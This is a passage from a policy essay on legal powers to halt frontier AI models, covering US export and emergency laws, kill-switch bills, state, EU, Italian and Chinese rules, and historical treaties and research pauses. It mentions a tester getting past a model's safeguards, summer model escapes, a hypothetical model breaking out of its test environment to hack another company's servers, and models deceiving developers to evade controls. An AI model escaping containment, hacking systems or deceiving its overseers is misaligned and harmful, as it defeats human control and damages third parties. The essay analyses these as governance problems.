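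The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known to the government. R Street objected in *The Fable Fiasco* that the same trick worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told lawmakers the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported.

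### Why the order might have failed in court

US export law covers "technology" as well as physical goods. Under its deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when a foreigner types a question into Fable.

The model's weights are the easiest case for control, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees may include the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Commerce could also try to control the model's answers, since instructions for a cyberweapon might count as information necessary to develop a controlled item. However, the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

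Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to call access to a running model a release of technology. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but it cut off people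 from every country.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The 2018 statute exempts export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a future challenger would have to show that the department had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

Even a lawful export order can't stop a developer from training models. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship and residence, it could have kept selling both models to Americans while its American staff worked on a successor. A similar order would disrupt a developer with such a check much less.

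### Production orders and economic emergencies

The Defense Production Act looks more promising at first because it governs American industry directly. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the president can require companies to fill defense contracts first and can allocate services and facilities on whatever terms he thinks national defense requires. Read literally, the allocation power would let him allocate no data center capacity to training large models.

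In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines because it needed their workers and machinery for other metals. It used a wartime allocation power worded much like the one in the Defense Production Act. The owners demanded compensation, and the Supreme Court refused it in 1958. That case would give a president a decent argument for halting training runs to free chips for the military. The argument would be weaker if the president halted them because the models were dangerous, since the statute is meant to increase production and the order's only purpose would be to prevent it.

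The act also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds it scarce, critical and essential to defense. Judges applying the major questions doctrine would look for clearer authorization than a phrase about allocating facilities. Developers could add a First Amendment claim, since courts have not settled whether decisions about training a model are protected expression. Even if a halt survived these challenges, the penalties for violating it would be modest, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, though executives would take the prison term more seriously than the fine.

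The Defense Production Act's power to demand information, which Biden used in 2023, has a firmer legal basis. Mandatory reports on an escaped model would resemble those Commerce has already collected. Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Trump evidently considers it still in force, since he invoked it again on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, as EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the act for five years but add conditions on the priority and allocation powers.

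The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is less suited to stopping an AI system. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. He could use that power against a Chinese investor in an American lab, but not against a training run whose money, staff and customers are all American. The act also bars controls on "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A model's answers arguably fall under it too. The 2026 tariff ruling makes courts even less likely to find an unstated power in the act.

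A president who relied only on his constitutional powers to halt an AI system would be in a legal position close to Truman's in 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down his seizure of the steel mills. The developer's lawyers would point to the bills on shutting down AI that Congress has considered and not passed.

Other federal powers pressure a company without stopping it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It then declared the company a supply chain risk instead, a designation that Lawfare argued went beyond the statute. Even under a lawful designation, a developer would lose only its government business.

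The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models, but the process is slow. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. Two years later, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition in its stores. Both cases concerned harm to consumers, which would be hard to show for a model that no consumer had used.

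These powers do little once a developer has published a model's weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### The bills blocked in September

After the escapes of the summer, two senators tried to give the government clearer powers. In mid-September one of them, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, known as the "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Bolt (2026), who agreed with Paul, reports in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* that his reasons included the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better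 first.

On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Ted Cruz objected. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with the 30 days developers may offer under Trump's June order (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

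Kennedy and Warner had both asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, so one objection is little evidence of how the other 99 would have voted. Little time remained afterward, because senators were about to leave for the November elections. Warner promised to keep trying, but neither bill has become law, and both will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

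A Senate draft from wider negotiations would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) thought it unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. In November, lawmakers formed a bipartisan caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

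Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that a House bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to obey. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that defying an emergency shutdown could cost up to $20 million a day, but it describes the power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, which would mean the department could not act before then.

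Supporters of new legislation disagree about how much it should add to existing law. In a coalition letter on September 16, ARI (2026) asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. Warner and four Democratic colleagues had asked the administration more basic questions in August about which statutes it relies on, what criteria it uses, and how a company can submit evidence or appeal. They also warned that unpredictable shutdowns push customers toward Chinese models, and wrote that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order.

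Some developers also want the government to have a statutory power. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. The June order gave the government the power to block a model without those protections. I think this is the best argument for a statute. Officials have already shown that they will switch off a model, so the rules for doing it should be written down. This argument doesn't depend on believing that AI threatens human survival.

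### California, New York and Florida

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives nobody the power to block a model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines.

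The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems during a hacking test and hurt nobody, the incident might well fall outside both categories.

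New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text closer to California's.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court on September 28, 2026, for an order that would stop OpenAI's model development (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). He filed in Highlands County, in rural central Florida (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), Uthmeier wants the company to build no new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT.

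A Florida judge considering a temporary injunction asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether irreparable harm would follow without the order, whether other remedies would be enough, and whether the order serves the public. Uthmeier's request about minors is fairly conventional, because it concerns Florida children using a product sold in Florida. His request to halt development is much more ambitious. OpenAI would argue that a single state was regulating engineers in California and computers in other states, and that no Florida statute requires a license to train a model. No court had ordered such a halt by early December. Such an order would show that a developer's most immediate legal risk can come from a county judge willing to apply a general consumer law.

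### The European Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal power to remove a general-purpose model from a market. Developers have had duties for these models since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on sale before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. When the EU amended the act in 2026, it postponed the main rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

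A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties in stages:

1. It can demand documents and other information under Article 91.
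2. It can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and demand access to it, including to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply or reduce a serious risk, and can ultimately make it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €900 million. Before the Commission orders a withdrawal, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, though officials can shorten this in an emergency.

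These powers are weaker before a model is released. The act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission has nevertheless advised that developers' duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run, and the requirement to give notice of a large run supports that reading. No court has yet decided what the Commission can do about a model that is not on sale in Europe. The case is easier for a model already on sale there, because the Commission could act without a legal argument as strained as the American theory of exports.

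### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy stopped two chatbots with a data protection law that predates both. On March 30, 2023, its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. The order did not require OpenAI to shut ChatGPT down, but the chatbot can't operate without processing its users' messages, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

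ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The Garante had got a foreign company to change its product in four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, while people increasingly used tools for evading blocks to keep using ChatGPT.

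The Garante had more difficulty with DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply. On January 30, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights and run them on their own computer.

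Both orders show how quickly a regulator can act under a general law if it has a legal basis and needs no new finding that AI is dangerous. OpenAI negotiated because it wanted to keep its Italian customers. DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority over it, so the practical way to enforce the order was through the app stores.

### Filing and suspension in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the filing. Officials call it a filing, but it works much like a license because a provider whose application stalls can't launch.

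Chinese officials can inspect an AI provider, make it explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to fix problems. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked inside China. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, regulators took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents.

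Most of these Chinese rules concern content. Under the technical standard behind the filing, providers test a model with at least 2,000 questions, and the list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". The standard includes no test of whether a model can break out of its controls. The interim measures also exempt research that does not involve offering a service to the Chinese public. A lab could therefore train a far more dangerous model than any on the market without filing it, although officials in Beijing have considerable informal influence over a company they want to stop.

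### An escape two weeks before release

Suppose a Californian developer plans to release a model in two weeks. During a test, the model breaks out of its closed environment and hacks another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, the weights stay with the developer, and engineers shut the model down that night. The developer still wants to release it on schedule. To consider China's powers, suppose the same happens at a Chinese lab.

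| Government | First day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Can require a license before foreigners use or handle the model | Can keep the license rule and demand reports; a court may have suspended either | Can enforce a formal export rule, or a new statute if Congress has passed one |
| California | Can compel little unless the escape meets the law's definition | Should have an incident report if it does | Can seek fines for a missed or false report |
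| European Union | Can ask questions, with uncertain power to compel answers | Can demand documents and test access if the model is on sale in Europe | Can order a withdrawal and fine the developer |
| Italy | Can act only if the case involves personal data it has power over | Can stop the service from processing users' data | Can fine the developer under data protection law |
| China | Can demand an incident report and hold up the filing | Can inspect the service and suspend it | Can write new binding rules |

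The U.S. Commerce Department could send another letter on the first evening. Without a way to verify users' citizenship and residence, the developer would probably have to postpone the model's release worldwide. It could still use the model internally if foreign staff had no access to it. Prosecutors could get a search warrant for the developer's logs, but the main hacking offenses require intent, which the engineers did not have. The NSA could offer to examine the model under the June framework, but the developer could decline.

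The EU's powers over the model would depend on whether it had been released. On the first day, before release, the AI Office would have to argue about whether the AI Act applied. If the developer had signed the EU's code of practice, it would have to send the office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The office might also warn the developer before release that it would open an investigation as soon as the model went on sale, which could persuade the company to delay at least its European launch. By the end of the month, the model would have been on sale for two weeks, and the office could demand access and begin its own tests. A full case ending in a withdrawal and a fine could easily take most of the year.

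Chinese officials would face the fewest legal obstacles to stopping an AI system. They could block its public launch by holding up the filing, and a lawsuit would be unlikely to make them let it through. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators must also report a relatively major cybersecurity incident within four hours, or within one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. Having these powers doesn't mean officials would want to stop one of China's strongest labs.

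Governments would find it hardest to compel a halt to the research itself. The Californian developer could cancel the release and keep using the model to write code and train its successor. No American or European statute clearly lets an official forbid that on the first day, and in the United States that would still be true a year later unless Congress had passed a law.

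## Whether earlier treaties and pauses changed behaviour

American and European officials have no clear power to halt frontier AI research, so a halt would need a new law, treaty or promise. Supporters of a halt often cite the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, while skeptics can point to the secret Soviet germ weapons program. Statistical studies are less selective than these examples, but their results are less clear.

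### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether international treaties achieve their aims. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for their results to be pooled, and the team analyzed 53 treaties.

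The studies measured outcomes as varied as trade flows and child labor. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If one treaty raised trade by 10% with a standard error of 5 points, Z is 2. If another raised it by 1% with a standard error of 0.25 points, Z is 4, although the effect is much smaller. The pooled figures therefore show how confidently researchers can tell an effect from zero, but not how large it is.

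Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effect. The team found no measurable gain in the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security). In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments to be cautious about calls for new treaties outside trade and finance. Their title is stronger than their evidence, because they also say that researchers have studied many of these treaties too little to tell whether they work. The 53 treaties studied are also not a random sample of the world's more than 250,000.

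The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to help. By this standard, the Council of Europe's AI convention looks weak, since it relies on reports, hearings and oversight bodies and has no sanctions. But governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply, so sanctions may have less effect than the correlation suggests.

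Two other studies found limited effects. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examines 27 trade agreements that the United States made under a 1934 statute, and finds that they raised American imports of specific products but not total imports from the partner countries. Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* covers six international environmental bodies, and finds that countries had slightly cleaner air when the bodies working with them performed better. Fine-particle pollution was about 3% lower at the best level of performance than at the worst.

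### States choose which treaties to join

Suppose ten countries ban a weapon that none of them wanted. All ten will comply, and the ban will have changed nothing. Jana von Stein described this selection problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, published in 2005. If states sign only when conditions already favor compliance, a comparison of signers and non-signers can't separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of those conditions. (Studies of AI companies' voluntary promises have the same problem.)

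Von Stein reexamined an International Monetary Fund rule that commits countries not to restrict payments for trade and other everyday dealings abroad. Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein put the figure at 13 points. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that most of the gap came from other changes von Stein had made to the statistical model. Without those changes, correcting for which countries chose to accept the rule lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13. They also argued that a treaty can both screen for countries that intend to comply and constrain them afterwards. A government that sincerely means to comply may still be tempted to cheat a few years later, and it will resist harder if it has staked its reputation on complying.

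The problem is worse for weapons treaties because governments hide their intentions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no effect. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that a country's yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. However, no matching method can fully account for governments that secretly want nuclear weapons, because they have every reason to look like governments that don't.

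Better monitoring can also make a treaty look harmful. Hoffman's team found that the UN's convention on children's rights was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. Christopher Fariss argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that human rights monitors have become stricter, which hides real improvements. Using data adjusted for this, he found that countries that ratified human rights treaties respected those rights more. If a treaty required AI developers to report escapes and break-ins, recorded incidents would probably rise in its first years even if models became safer.

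### Punishing only the cheat

Climate agreements suggest why enforcement might matter. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* estimates what each country's emissions would have been without a given treaty, using a weighted average of countries that had not taken on the same commitments. The Kyoto Protocol shows no effect once the estimate accounts for how rich and democratic its members already were. Without that adjustment, it appears to have cut emissions by about 25% of their 1990 level. The Paris Agreement shows no clear effect either.

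The same method does show an effect for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the ozone treaty. Countries with strict targets cut their emissions of these gases each year by about 12% of their 1990 level.

Under Kyoto and Paris, the only punishment for cheating is that other countries may stop cutting emissions too, which harms everyone. The paper calls this "collective reciprocity". Kigali uses "club reciprocity", in which members can deny a cheating country something valuable, such as trade or financial aid, without hurting themselves much. Kigali is only one success, and replacing a refrigerant is easier than replacing coal and oil, so the treaty's design probably doesn't fully explain why it did better than Kyoto and Paris.

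Most proposals for pacing AI resemble Kyoto in this respect. If one developer cheated, the others would start racing again, and the danger would return for all of them. A club would need something it could withhold from only the cheating developer. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate because so few companies make them.

### Six attempts at restraint

Averages reveal little about how a particular limit works or fails. Six well-known cases cover most of the legal forms now proposed for AI.

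| Case | Trigger | Legal form | Duration | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Fear of fallout | Matching declarations by three governments | November 1958 to August 1961 | Seismographs and air samples, no inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Biological Weapons Convention | US renunciation of germ weapons in 1969 | Treaty | Since 1975, with no end date | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
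| Recombinant DNA pause | A planned experiment with a tumor virus | Scientists' open letter | July 1974 to February 1975 | Colleagues and funders | Held until safety rules replaced it |
| Montreal Protocol | Damage to the ozone layer | Treaty | Since 1989, with no end date | National reports and air monitoring | Production fell by more than 99% |
| Gain-of-function pause | Accidents in US government laboratories | White House funding policy | October 2014 to December 2017 | Grant officials | Held for federal grants, with exemptions |
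| Norm against heritable genome editing | Birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 | National laws and scientists' statements | Open-ended | Regulators, clinics and colleagues | One more birth from the same experiment in 2019; no others publicly known by 2025 |

### The nuclear test moratorium

In August 1958 Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". This would now be called conditional pacing. The talks opened in Geneva on October 31, but the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days. Eisenhower complained publicly in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but he kept to the pause, as did Britain. The Soviet tests then stopped.

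The negotiators never agreed on inspections. Seismographs could detect large explosions, but experts doubted that they could tell a small underground test from an earthquake. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. The American pledge not to test expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. From then on, the moratorium had no end date and no agreed condition for ending it. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

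Pressure to resume nuclear testing grew in both countries. By July 1961 Americans favored testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. This should worry anyone who relies on current polls in favor of slowing AI. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. In a secret estimate, the CIA (1961) concluded that the Berlin crisis "almost certainly played a major role" in the decision. American analysts also believed that Soviet commanders wanted to try out new weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961).

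The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests in the next three months, including the largest bomb ever exploded, while Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reported more than 50. Either number would have taken long preparation. The series is the best historical example of the overhang that critics of an AI pause predict, because the weapons laboratories had kept designing and had a stock of ideas to test. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

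The moratorium still contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. By then the two sides had spent years working through the technical questions, and they gave up on the hardest one, which was how to verify a ban on underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but allowed them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have kept to those bans. There was much less fallout as a result, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

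AI resembles nuclear testing in that a few rivals lead the field and each fears being the only one to stop. But instruments thousands of miles away can detect a bomb test but not a training run. No one made money from testing, either, whereas a frontier developer that pauses gives up revenue as well as a strategic position.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. That made a treaty easy to write. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

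The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The scale of the program became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

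Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were also violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise. The treaty may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret arsenal gives a bigger advantage when the other side has destroyed its own. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats.

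Of the six cases, this is the most troubling for anyone drafting an AI treaty. Biology and AI are both dual-use. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can contain the same fermenters, and a data center can run either a hospital's software or a forbidden training job. AI is easier to police in one way, because frontier training needs far more equipment and electricity than growing anthrax does. But the incentives for restraint are much weaker, because Nixon gave up weapons that his generals could do without, whereas generals don't think they can do without AI.

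### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

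About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines that bound anyone it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

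Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and their members knew one another. The leaders of the field had already given up the experiments they were asking colleagues to give up. It also helped that the pause was short and that someone found a safer way to get the same results.

Organizers of AI pause letters have often hoped to repeat Asilomar, and the 2023 letter borrowed much of its form. But Berg's group could describe the forbidden experiments in a few lines, and it had no shareholders. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, opened in 1976, after the pause ended. AI researchers also don't yet have an equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which would be a model that is as useful as the others but can't survive outside its test environment.

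### The Montreal Protocol

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The first version required only a 50% cut in five CFCs and a freeze on three related chemicals. The parties then tightened it repeatedly. They can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and the vote binds every member.

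Chemnick (2022), in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, attributes the treaty's success to universal membership, penalties for countries that break the rules, and money for poorer countries that could not otherwise have met their targets. Members also had to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Rooper (2024) cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by 2040, although the hole over Antarctica should take a couple of decades longer.

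The chemical industry made it much easier to limit CFCs. A few large companies produced most of the world's supply, and the biggest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported, based on atmospheric measurements, that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, a violation inspectors had missed. Researchers later used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the CFC to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

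The comparison with CFCs is strongest on supply, because AI chips come from a supply chain at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. But computation, unlike CFC emissions, leaves nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. DuPont also had a substitute for CFCs to sell. Existing models and specialized systems could replace a more powerful general model for some purposes, but not for a company or government that wants the most powerful one.

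### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new abilities, sometimes to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

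The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing such experiments before funding them. The process was narrow, and officials sent only a handful of projects through it. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on the most dangerous work.

Officials could impose the pause quickly, without a new statute, because they were paying for the research. The policy did not cover private or foreign laboratories. Officials also had to judge whether a given experiment counted. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project involving modified bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, a decision critics still attack.

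There is a similar disagreement over which AI models count as "frontier" models. The funding power is harder to apply to AI, because OpenAI and Google don't depend on federal research grants. If the American government stopped paying for frontier AI, it would affect universities and a few contractors but hardly slow the leading companies.

### The norm against editing future generations

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their descendants could inherit the changes. Scientists at a 2015 summit had already agreed that it would be irresponsible to try this yet. Almost everyone in the field condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later added a specific offense to its criminal code.

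In 2019 a group of prominent scientists, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, lasting perhaps five years. Countries never agreed to one, and restraint depends instead on separate national rules. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, a few of them with exceptions. Since 2015, Congress has barred US regulators from considering applications for clinical trials.

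So far the patchwork of rules on embryo editing has worked better than its legal force might suggest. Demand is low because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. Breaking the rules also requires a fertility clinic, willing parents and a nine-month pregnancy. But the norm is coming under more strain: in 2025 American start-ups raised money to develop embryo editing, saying they would begin with research.

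Gene-editing tools are cheap and the knowledge is public, as with a published AI model, so one determined group can break the rule against editing human embryos for pregnancy. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, counting one born later, and governments had time to react, but the first violation of a ban on superintelligence might not give them that time.

### What separated the cases that held

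The six cases only partly support a lesson often drawn from them, that the group of countries should be kept small. Poirier similarly told Nautilus that treaties among a handful of countries seem to do better. But the test moratorium collapsed with only three governments involved, while the Montreal Protocol has nearly 200 members. The number of organizations able to do what an agreement forbids may matter more than the number of signatories. Few organizations could produce CFCs or splice genes at the time, and few can train frontier models today.

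How easily violations can be seen seems to affect how a limit fails more than whether it fails. The Soviet Union could not secretly test a large bomb in the atmosphere, so it ended the moratorium openly, and the United States could respond within days. But it hid its germ weapons for almost 20 years. China or the United States could still openly withdraw from an AI agreement with good monitoring, but the other side would not take years to find out.

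Earlier restrictions seem to have held mainly where people had an acceptable alternative. CFC makers had replacement chemicals, geneticists had safer bacteria, parents had embryo screening, and the superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 test ban treaty. But the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program after the 1972 ban despite having thousands of nuclear weapons, so an alternative may not be enough without inspections. Six cases can't prove any of this, but they suggest that a ban on a few especially dangerous kinds of AI research, with other routes left open, would be easier to sustain than a cap on the whole field.

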